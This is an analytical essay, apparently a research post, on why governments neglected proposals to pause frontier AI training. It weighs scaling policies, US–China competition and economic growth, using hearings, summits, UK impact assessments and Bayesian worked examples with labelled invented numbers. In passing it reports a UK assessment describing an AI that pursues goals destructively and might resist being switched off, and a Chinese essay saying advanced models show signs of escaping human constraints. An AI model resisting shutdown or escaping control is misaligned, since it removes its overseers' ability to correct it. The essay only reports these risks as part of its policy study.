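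Why an official rejected a pause is a separate question from whether governments would otherwise have seriously considered one. A memo might prove that an official struck out a pause because of scaling policies. Without those policies, a colleague might have struck it out the next day for fear of China. The claim that scaling policies displaced a pause would then be true as an account of what happened, but campaigners would be wrong to infer that a pause would otherwise have received serious consideration.

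A back-up cause is one that would have produced neglect if the main cause had been absent. Such causes are hard to detect because once a pause was off the agenda, nobody needed to write down the other objections to it. The best evidence comes from times and places where one of the suspected causes was missing. In Britain in April 2023, before scaling policies existed, other causes were enough to produce neglect for a few weeks, though this doesn't prove that they would have been enough for three years.

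### A hypothetical example with numbers

Some researchers express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. The rule for using it comes from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one government neglected a pause because of either displacement or competition with China, but not both. Before looking at the archive, a researcher thinks competition is four times as likely as displacement, so the prior odds of displacement are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

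The researcher searches for the memo described above, in which an official drops a pause because scaling policies already cover the risk. The probability of finding one is 0.30 if displacement is the cause, since officials rarely record why they left something out, and 0.03 if competition is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, so finding the memo raises the odds of displacement from 1:4 to 10:4, and its probability from 20% to about 71%.

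The same result is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary governments. Displacement is the true explanation for 200 of them and competition for 800. The researcher finds a memo in 60 of the 200 and in 24 of the 800. Displacement is therefore the explanation for 60 of the 84 governments with a memo, or 71%.

If the researcher searches and finds no memo, the probability that displacement is the explanation falls only to about 15% (140 of the 916 governments without a memo), because most governments where it is the explanation would not have left one.

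The table adds two invented variations, both with the same starting probability of 20%.

| Evidence | Probability under displacement | Probability under competition | Displacement if found | Displacement if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo that drops a pause because of scaling policies | 0.30 | 0.03 | 71% | 15% |
| The same memo, if officials who feared China often used scaling policies as a polite excuse | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% | 17% |
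| Proof that officials had read a scaling policy before they dropped a pause | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% | 3% |

The last row is a numerical example of a hoop test. Finding the evidence raises the probability of displacement only a little, because many officials would have read a scaling policy anyway, but finding none after a thorough search would nearly rule displacement out.

The middle row is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to settle the question with a single document. The memo is the same in both versions, but a change in the researcher's opinion of how officials make excuses reduces a strong result to a modest one.

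### The dispute over numbers

Political scientists disagree about whether such calculations help. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, gave step-by-step guidelines for them. Supporters say that Bayesian reasoning lets researchers fully compare rival explanations and keeps them from fitting explanations to the evidence afterward. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, agreed that it offers a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concluded that the method, as it stood, introduced more bias than it removed.

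One of Zaks's main objections, which follows from her earlier work, is that the simple calculation assumes only one explanation is true, whereas many scholars argue only that some neglected factor "matters, too". In her example, greed and grievance might both drive people to join rebellions. She also asked what a researcher should do if they think of a new explanation halfway through. Giving it equal odds would ignore what the researcher has already learned, and adjusting the odds for the evidence so far might count that evidence twice.

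Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) that explanations can exclude one another and still share causes. They gave the example of two possible causes of democratic uprisings, stolen elections and independent religious or nationalist leaders. Stolen elections might be the central cause, or the leaders might be. Uprisings might require both. They might require the leaders, with stolen elections making the leaders' appeals more effective. Or each cause might independently add to the chance of an uprising. Only one of these five accounts can be true, although three of them involve both causes. When a researcher thinks of an explanation late, they advise setting its odds without the evidence and then weighing all the evidence again.

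They also attacked a formula that Zaks had proposed for congruent explanations. It gives the probability of finding a clue when two explanations are both true:

P(clue, if both are true) = 1 − P(no clue, if A is true) × P(no clue, if B is true)

Suppose the clue has a probability of 0.5 under each explanation, A and B. The formula then gives it a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if both are true. But if B is a broader theory that implies A, "both are true" means the same as "B is true", so the probability must be 0.5. The formula therefore fails as a general rule. This objection doesn't affect Zaks's four relationships, because they describe how causes can combine and don't depend on the formula.

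Applying the advice of Bennett and colleagues to the invented memo shows how much the result depends on which explanations are listed. If the starting probabilities are 20% for displacement alone, 50% for competition alone and 30% for both together, competition again has an 80% chance of having played some part. If the memo is as likely under "both" as under displacement alone, finding it lowers that chance to 64%. In the simpler version, which did not allow for both, the same memo lowered it from 80% to 29%.

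The Bayesians have the stronger argument on logic, but the practical difficulty remains. Nobody has counted how often governments write memos of this kind, so 0.30 and 0.03 can only be guesses, and errors grow when researchers multiply several guesses together. If three officials had copied the same briefing, the second and third memos would add almost nothing, yet multiplying a likelihood ratio of 10 for each memo would make displacement seem more than 99% probable. For explaining the neglect of a pause, the numbers are most useful as a check, because a researcher can try a range of plausible ratios and see whether the conclusion holds.

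### Traces in the outcome itself

Even a complete chain of events may not prove causation. Officials may have read a scaling policy in October and left a pause out of a paper in November for some other reason. Some philosophers doubt that evidence from within a single case can ever prove causation, because it cannot show what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend comparing the case with similar ones where that cause was missing, but Wang objects that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find.

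As a partial solution, Wang proposes examining the outcome more closely. Different causes may produce the same general kind of outcome, but they usually give it different features. Wang's main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh crime laws that the US Congress passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as an issue to regain control over racial matters. Two rival explanations were that Congress was responding to rising crime and that it was yielding to public anger at the civil rights movement.

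Weaver's evidence was the content and timing of the laws and who backed them. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 measures against rioting, although crime was rising fastest in rural areas and property offences accounted for most of the increase. Conservatives also rewrote a funding bill so that police grants went to state governments instead of cities, a technical change that few voters would have noticed, let alone demanded. Crime had been rising for years before these politicians took it up, and the public showed little concern about it until 1966, after the first bills. The same senators had earlier used crime as an argument for segregation.

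When a policy paper leaves out a pause, its date, authors and other contents still offer evidence of why, though less than a statute would. The measures it includes may be the most revealing. A government that put growth first would probably resist licensing and compulsory testing as well as a pause, since all three impose costs on companies. If scaling policies displaced the pause, officials should have kept demanding tests and safeguards and dropped only the option of stopping. A government that feared China might have left room to reconsider a pause if China agreed to stop too.

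In its papers from the autumn of 2023, the British government asked companies for safeguards and gave responsible capability scaling a prominent place. This fits fairly well with the idea that responsible scaling policies displaced a pause. The timing fits less well, because governments had begun neglecting a pause that spring.

Such arguments rest on assumptions about how officials behave, as Wang acknowledges. A ministry devoted to growth might accept cheap safety tests to reassure the public, and its papers would look much like those of a ministry influenced by scaling policies. Weaver's evidence about police grants is strong because her rivals' explanations gave no reason to expect such an obscure change. The equivalent for the displacement claim would be an equally obscure detail of a scaling policy appearing in a government's own reasons for not considering a pause.

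## Competition between the United States and China

On the day the Future of Life Institute's letter came out, American politicians objected to a pause, mainly because of China. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, wanted evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would stop too. Otherwise, he said in Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*, a six-month pause could put the United States six months to a year behind. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, agreed that adversaries would carry on regardless.

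Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Leadership in AI decides national power.
2. China would not stop training its own systems if the United States stopped.
3. A pause would therefore hand China the lead.
4. So the United States should not pause.

Step 3 follows only if the pause would last long enough for China to catch up. Step 4 also depends on the judgement that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers a pause might reduce.

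Even if every step of the argument is right, it applies only if the United States pauses alone. The result would be different if China paused too.

| | China continues | China pauses |
|---|---|---|
| United States continues | Both advance | The American lead grows |
| United States pauses | The American lead shrinks or disappears | The American lead stays roughly the same |

The argument covers only the two outcomes in which China continues. It is not a reason to refuse a mutual pause, which would leave the United States ahead. Rounds's objection was limited in the same way, since he asked for evidence that China would also pause. To reject a mutual pause, an opponent needs a further claim, for instance that China would never agree or would cheat undetected.

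### Congress and the White House

Not all senators shared Rounds's view in March 2023. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and JD Vance, a Republican, told Fox News that the warnings from industry warranted caution. Both spoke of caution in general, not of a six-month halt. Vance addressed the Paris summit as vice-president two years later.

Three weeks later, on 19 April, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee discussed the idea at a hearing on AI and defence. According to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*, Rounds called AI "the determining factor in all future great power competition" and said that pausing while competitors leapt ahead was the greater risk. All three witnesses agreed with him. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND Corporation, doubted that anyone could verify an international pause and did not see how the United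 States would use the time.

The other two witnesses worried more about influence than about weapons. According to Fox News, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir told the senators that China required its generative models to display socialist characteristics, and that such models might become the world standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, thought that a pause would give up leadership on ethics and norms. This worry doesn't fit the letter very well, because American companies could have kept improving and selling their existing systems. Palantir sold AI to the Pentagon, and the witnesses urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

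The hearing is some evidence against the displacement claim, because senators and witnesses already preferred regulation to a halt five months before the first scaling policy appeared. The subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, asked the witnesses for more detailed ideas. Matheny suggested licences for new models, reports on large computing clusters and tighter export controls.

Senator Rounds rejected a pause rather than neglecting it, but his opinion was not a government assessment. Fox News wrote that Washington had largely ignored the idea, for many of the same reasons the witnesses gave. Rejection by individuals is consistent with neglect by the government, because officials have little reason to study a proposal when influential people already have a short answer to it.

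At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. A Republican member compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Another, Dusty Johnson, asked whether insisting on safety would reduce the country's chances of winning. Thomas Mahnken, the head of a defence think tank, replied that he worried more about moving too slowly. He also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

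Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the same committee that there were two races. The first was a contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted the United States to win through deregulation and faster adoption. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he thought no country could win. To address the second, he favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, provided that each side could verify what the other did.

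Beall's testimony shows that somebody can fear China and still want a mutual limit. But his division between a commercial race and a race to superintelligence is hard to apply. The same companies compete in both, using the same chips and often the same models, so a limit on superintelligence would probably slow some of the commercial work he wanted to accelerate.

The Trump administration made no such division when it published its AI Action Plan a month later. The plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory as "imperative", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The plan's first line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance. The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up infrastructure construction and buy more AI for government, according to Transformer's *How Silicon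 Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

A government that defines its goal as winning a race has largely ruled out a pause before it considers its options. Competition could therefore lead governments to neglect a pause as well as to reject one. Competition also explains this plan better than scaling policies do, because the administration mostly wanted fewer rules rather than more safeguards.

### What a lead is worth

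The belief that AI leadership decides national power comes in a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, the first country to build AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that nobody can challenge it. Transformer traces this idea through the Biden administration, where some officials expected AGI soon and thought that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In the weak version, better AI gives a country stronger cyber defences, better weapons and a richer economy, as other technologies have done.

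The strong version has many critics. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. He argues that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, so the contest has no single finish line. Some members of the Trump administration are sceptical too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, who then led AI policy there, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

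If Sacks's definition is right, a short pause in training the largest models would do less harm than the race argument implies, because companies win customers with price, reliability and distribution as well as capability. A pause would still do some harm, because buyers would eventually notice that American models had stopped improving.

The strong version has a different problem because it also strengthens the case for stopping. Supporters of a pause fear that nobody can control AI powerful enough to give one country lasting control over others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing adds to this danger by taking time and money from safety research and rewarding whoever skips the most precautions. They quote a warning from other researchers that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control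 of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. An official who accepted that risk would have to think that a Chinese lead in AI was worse than a substantial chance of catastrophe for everyone, including China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, answered this objection in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it when the danger grew, and use the time to make its systems safe. His case for racing therefore includes a later pause, taken while the country is still ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this pause would happen, because they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

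### Is China racing, and would it stop?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, attacked the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. In his view, the current race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

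Chinese policy gives him a good deal of support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted AI to spread through the economy and help replace a growth model based on cheap exports. Transformer found that China's main plan for this, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious government project to build AGI would require.

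These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer based its article on a paper its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for the same point. All of them depend largely on public documents, which would not reveal a secret programme. However, another literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that critics have long accused the narrative's promoters of exaggerating Chinese capabilities and serving commercial interests.

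The situation may also be changing. By November 2026 the leaders of some Chinese laboratories were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) wrote that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He had the impression that Chinese companies now took AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

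More importantly, a country that isn't racing to build AGI may still refuse to pause AI development. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence weakens Krishnamoorthi's claim about an all-out push for AGI, but it does much less to weaken Rounds's claim, which required only that Chinese companies would keep training models while American companies stopped. Companies that want to sell AI to factories and hospitals have a strong reason to keep training models.

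Chinese officials could have shown interest in a pause in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and American leaders refused. Instead, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, and he criticised fear-mongering and confrontation. Commentators in the state-run Global Times were blunter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted a telecoms expert who said that those struggling to keep a lead want everyone else to slow down. Amodei had made such suspicions easy by combining his proposal with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

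Two months later, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In the article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan warned that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and argued that no country could manage such risks alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

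Mahnken's suspicion that China had no debate about risk is therefore out of date, and was doubtful even in 2025. Four months before he voiced it, Chinese experts with government support launched a national AI safety association, which proposed international work to prevent substantial risks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have since been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

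But Qing Yuan did not call for a slowdown. The essay proposes gradual steps towards international governance, beginning with using AI to help regulators keep up. Qing Yuan also complained at length about inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. According to the essay, "certain countries" have imposed repeated export controls, which have damaged trust between the major powers and made joint work on risk assessment harder.

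If that complaint is right, a mutual pause has a serious flaw, because preserving the American lead would keep China in second place. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Step 2 of the race argument is thus probably true for a unilateral pause, but nobody knows what China would do about a mutual one, because no American administration has made such an offer.

### How long a pause the lead could survive

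Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and pauses for *P* months while China continues at its usual speed. The lead afterwards is

*L* − *P*

A six-month pause by the United States alone would leave it four months ahead of China if it had started with a ten-month lead, but three months behind if it had started with a three-month lead.

In 2023 the American lead may have been long enough to allow a pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke date the first Chinese models to match Western performance to early 2024, when Zhipu released GLM-4, most of a year after GPT-4. If they are right, the six-month pause that the letter requested would have ended before Chinese laboratories caught up. Rounds was right that a pause had a drawback, because on these dates it would have used up most of the American lead.

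The American lead has since narrowed. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Global Times has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, and a percentage on a benchmark is hard to convert into months. But the Austrian institute oiip also describes open models, many of them Chinese, consistently catching up with the leaders within months. The United States could well lose its lead today if it alone paused for six months, so the pause campaigners asked for in 2023 would be a larger sacrifice in 2026.

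The formula probably overstates the loss because it assumes Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Companies that follow a leader can learn from its published methods, and American developers accuse Chinese developers of training on the output of American models. If the leader stopped, the followers would lose some of that help.

The size of the American lead over China is also partly a result of American policy on chips. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and it could have kept or tightened those restrictions during a pause. Instead it later relaxed them, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials who cite the lead as a fixed obstacle to a pause leave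 out their own influence over it.

### The Washington summit and after

The United States and China began to talk about AI in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed its regulation at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and met again in Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) attributes the name to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thought made the intelligence sound fake. Chinese state media confirmed the agreement on the channel, as Naharnet reported in *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*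 (2026).

None of these measures would slow training. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, and on 26 September he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also refused to combine efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a breakthrough, according to Al Jazeera's account, reposted as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

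The tone was warmer when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the countries would keep competing but had to reduce risks together. The new dialogue would cover methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting Xi urged the two countries to co-ordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness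 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have agreed on some AI measures, though none that required either country to slow its progress. A mutual pause would require both to give up a great deal, so these agreements are only slight evidence that one is possible. They do make it harder to argue that China will not discuss the risks of AI.

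### Motive or justification

Officials may have failed to consider a pause because they feared China, or they may have used competition as a respectable justification for a choice they would have made anyway. Politicians would say the same things publicly in either case, so their private statements and what they chose to fund are better evidence than their speeches.

By that measure, the Biden administration was sincere. Senior officials told Axios on background that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The administration also imposed export controls that cost American chipmakers sales. This suggests that fear of China shaped its AI policy as a whole. That fear would have given officials a strong reason to dismiss a pause, though this evidence does not prove that they ever discussed one.

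However, American companies used the same argument long before anyone proposed a pause. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put the United States behind China. People who give the same reason against every restriction may well believe it, but it does little to explain why they oppose a particular one.

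If competition was the motive, officials should have been interested in a verified mutual pause, which would have removed the danger of falling behind. Rounds's first statement suggested such interest. At the April hearing he asked whether competitors might also take a break, and Matheny's answer was discouraging. Neither Fox News nor TechTarget mentions any request for further work on the question. The lack of a request would be understandable if the senators believed Matheny, but people who badly wanted an alternative would have pursued it further.

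Trump gave America's lead as his reason for refusing to co-operate. A leader who feared being overtaken should welcome a mutual pause, since it would preserve his lead. Trump seems to want a larger one. That motive is also competitive, but it differs from Rounds's, and no assurance about China would satisfy it. His remarks also count against Aschenbrenner's plan, because he believed he was far ahead and still showed no wish to give up any of that lead for safety. And since Trump regards the dangers as a hoax, he would have little reason to pause even without competition from China.

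If competition makes governments resist a pause, resistance should also be weaker in countries that have no chance of winning the race. For such countries, oiip argues, the game is "categorically different", because they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the most advanced models themselves. They still have a reason not to support a pause, since they benefit when open models catch up with the leaders, and a halt at the frontier would eventually slow the supply of these models. In July 2026, 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China, according to Asia Times (2026). They evidently wanted more AI, although joining a partnership doesn't show how they would respond to a proposal to stop training the largest models.

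Britain is a better test because its ministers were asked to respond to such proposals. It hosts important laboratories but is not competing with the United States and China for first place. Its government was no more receptive than theirs. Ministers did not answer the question in 2023 or 2026, and backbench peers, rather than ministers, talked about races and hostile states.

The prediction therefore fails in Britain, at least on the public record. British officials may have privately worried about weakening their main ally, in which case the rivalry influenced them indirectly. Otherwise, something other than competition with China was enough to keep a pause off the British agenda.

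## Economic growth and innovation

Britain is not competing for first place in AI, yet its ministers avoided the subject of a pause. A desire for economic growth could explain why. Governments may have expected AI to make their own economies more productive, and may not have wanted to delay that because of a danger they thought uncertain.

Politicians often mention growth and competition together, but they are separate motives. A government that wants growth cares how much its country produces, while one that fears a rival cares about its relative position. A verified worldwide pause would leave countries' relative positions roughly unchanged but still postpone some output, so a government that wants growth would have a reason to oppose it.

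| Proposal | Growth predicts | Competition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One country pauses alone | Resistance | Resistance |
| Every country pauses, with verification | Resistance | Acceptance, at least by the leader |
| One country stops new training but keeps using existing models | Weaker resistance | Resistance while rivals keep training |

The distinction is less clear when officials worry that AI companies will move abroad. This worry is about a country's own output, but it would disappear if every country paused. Strictly, the growth explanation applies only to governments that would object to losing output even then.

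### Britain's list of options

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) sets out this reasoning and compares the costs and benefits of several ways to regulate AI. It is dated 23 March 2023, one day after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter and six months before the first scaling policy, so British officials must have drawn up their options before either could influence them.

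The department wrote that governments "must balance a trade-off between innovation and risk management". It said that leaving the rules alone would mean accepting AI's harms "as a by-product of progress", while regulating too heavily might stifle investment and make the country less competitive. It cited estimates that complying with the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025.

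The department estimated that British businesses spent about £63 billion on AI technology and related labour in 2020, and it forecast that this would rise to £119 billion in 2025 and £387 billion in 2040. Annual investment in British AI companies had risen from £252 million in 2015 to more than £2.8 billion in 2021. These figures measure spending, which may not increase output by the same amount. The forecasts also assumed that businesses would overcome many of the obstacles to using AI.

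The department then compared four options.

| Option | What the government would do | New prohibitions | Net cost over ten years, where officials could put a price on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | Baseline |
| 1 | Ask existing regulators to follow voluntary principles | None | £168 million |
| 2 (preferred) | Give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, with central support | None | £351 million |
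| 3 | Create an AI regulator and copy the draft EU law | Certain uses of AI | £7.5 billion |

None of these options would have halted or slowed the development of more capable AI. Even option 3, which officials labelled "Do maximum", would have banned only certain uses, such as social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by police in public places. Officials had already dropped two other ideas, quality ratings and minimum requirements for all AI systems, and neither involved a halt.

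The officials knew about the most serious danger, existential risk from AGI, and classed it as an externality, the economists' term for a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. They described an AI system that pursues a useful goal by destructive means and might resist being switched off, citing the Future of Life Institute, which was about to make headlines with its letter. They concluded that it would be prudent to build the capacity to regulate such risks. Option 2 therefore included staff to watch for emerging risks, but no option limited the work that might create them.

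The department's method helps explain the gap. Officials judged each option against three objectives: growth and prosperity, public trust, and Britain's position as a global leader in AI. They proposed to track progress through measures such as investment, the number of businesses using AI, and the share of citizens who had experienced harm from it. None of these would capture a catastrophe that had not yet happened. A halt to development would have scored badly on growth and leadership, however much safer it made people. Officials using this method had little reason to list a pause as an option, so a government that prioritises growth can neglect the idea without anyone rejecting it.

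Doing nothing was best on the costs and benefits the department could price, and option 2 was more than twice as expensive as option 1. Officials still preferred option 2 because they expected clear, co-ordinated rules to build trust and encourage businesses to adopt AI. They also admitted that neither theory nor evidence could settle whether regulation helps or hinders innovation. The growth priority therefore allowed regulation that officials could present as good for business, but not option 3, which they considered too burdensome even though they expected it to reduce harm the most.

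### The £3 billion estimate

The government had commissioned much of the supporting evidence from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* (2023) estimated that a central AI regulator could reduce Britain's AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 by £3 billion more than changing the rules in each sector would. The £3 billion is the difference between the two kinds of regulation, not the total cost of either.

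Frontier Economics reached the figure in four steps:

1. It projected the revenue of British AI developers with no new rules. It started from what businesses spend on AI, then removed imports and systems that businesses build for themselves.
2. It subtracted the revenue of firms that each kind of regulation would ban. It put these at 3.2% of AI firms under a central regulator and 1.6% under sectoral regulators.
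3. It added up the cost of compliance. It assumed that firms would pass half of this cost on to customers, and that a firm would close if the other half exceeded its profits. Firms that survived would cut research.
4. It allowed for greater public trust, which would raise sales, and for two years of uncertainty, which would deter investors.

Bans caused most of the lost revenue. Frontier expected sectoral regulators to ban fewer firms because they know their industries better, but it had no data on how many fewer, so it halved the percentage banned. It acknowledged that this part of the result was "assumption-driven". Compliance costs alone would have closed more firms under sectoral regulation, because some of its requirements applied to every AI firm. Frontier had tested its ideas mostly on AI companies, consulting 14 of them along with one regulator and two experts.

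The £3 billion is also small relative to the British AI industry's revenue, which the department put at about £11 billion in 2023. Even if that revenue never grew, the loss would be about 3% of the total over the decade.

Neither document is much help in estimating what a pause would cost. In the department's worked example for 2023, ordinary businesses that build AI for their own use would have paid £513 million of option 3's £562 million in compliance costs, and AI firms only £49 million. But a limit on the largest training runs would affect a handful of developers. Frontier's calculation left out the wider effects of regulation on AI research and development, the activity that a pause would interrupt.

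Both documents also estimated the costs of regulation much more fully than its benefits. Frontier could not put a total value on the harm that regulation would prevent, and it warned readers against relying on the numbers alone. In one of its illustrations, AI caused 1% of the £127 billion that workplace discrimination was said to cost Britain, and regulation prevented a tenth of that, for a benefit of about £100 million. The department repeated this example, but the only benefit it included in its totals was extra demand for AI products, so a reader who looked only at the totals would have concluded that safety was worth almost nothing.

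### Growth gains ground in 2025

Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By January 2025 it had not published a bill to introduce them. That month it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He wanted the government to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, create zones where companies could build data centres more quickly, and have regulators report every year on how they had helped AI to drive innovation and growth. He also recommended continued support for the government's AI Safety Institute.

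The plan is good evidence that growth had become the main purpose of British AI policy. It is weaker evidence about why a pause was missing, because a government influenced by scaling policies would also have kept the tests and left out the option of stopping. The delay to the promised bill is slightly stronger evidence for the growth explanation, because fear of discouraging investment gave ministers a reason to put off binding safeguards and scaling policies did not.

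The European Commission moved in the same direction. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package that would simplify several digital laws and delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The Commission presented the package as a way to save companies money and make Europe more competitive. Most of the affected rules concern uses of AI, for instance in recruitment or lending, so the package has little direct bearing on training.

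These moves came too late to have started the neglect, but the priority behind them was older. Britain had made becoming an "AI superpower" a goal in 2021.

### What AI has added so far

If governments neglected a pause to protect economic gains, those gains have so far been modest. The Harvard economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building and equipping data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was small because GDP measures what a country produces, and the United States imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports.

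The boom in AI companies' shares has also made investors richer and more willing to spend. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the two effects together had raised GDP by about 0.6%. He left out any gains from people using AI at work, which he called "debatable and not large".

A year earlier, Furman had estimated a much larger contribution. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, he calculated that US growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. For the earlier one, Furman subtracted this investment from the total and left everything else unchanged. For the later one, he simulated an economy without the boom, in which Americans would have imported less and interest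 rates would have been lower. The later estimate is the better guide to what AI investment has contributed. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that the investment boom had added much more to total demand than to GDP growth.

The effect on productivity, which matters more in the long run, is also hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), judges it small so far and attributes the recent improvement in American productivity to causes older than generative AI. It also finds that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar case. Output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a broader measure of efficiency, adjusted for how hard firms were working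 their existing staff and machines, rose by only 0.07%.

### Why expected gains can still drive policy

When a government considers a pause, the economic gains that matter are future ones, which could be large even if early gains are small. Carollo and colleagues described AI as having the features of a general-purpose technology, which raises productivity for many years as it spreads and people build other inventions on it. The IMF (2026) wrote that policymakers were still trying to work out whether they were witnessing a brief investment bubble or a lasting boom like the one information technology brought in the 1990s. This uncertainty gives governments some reason to avoid a policy that might forfeit a lasting boom.

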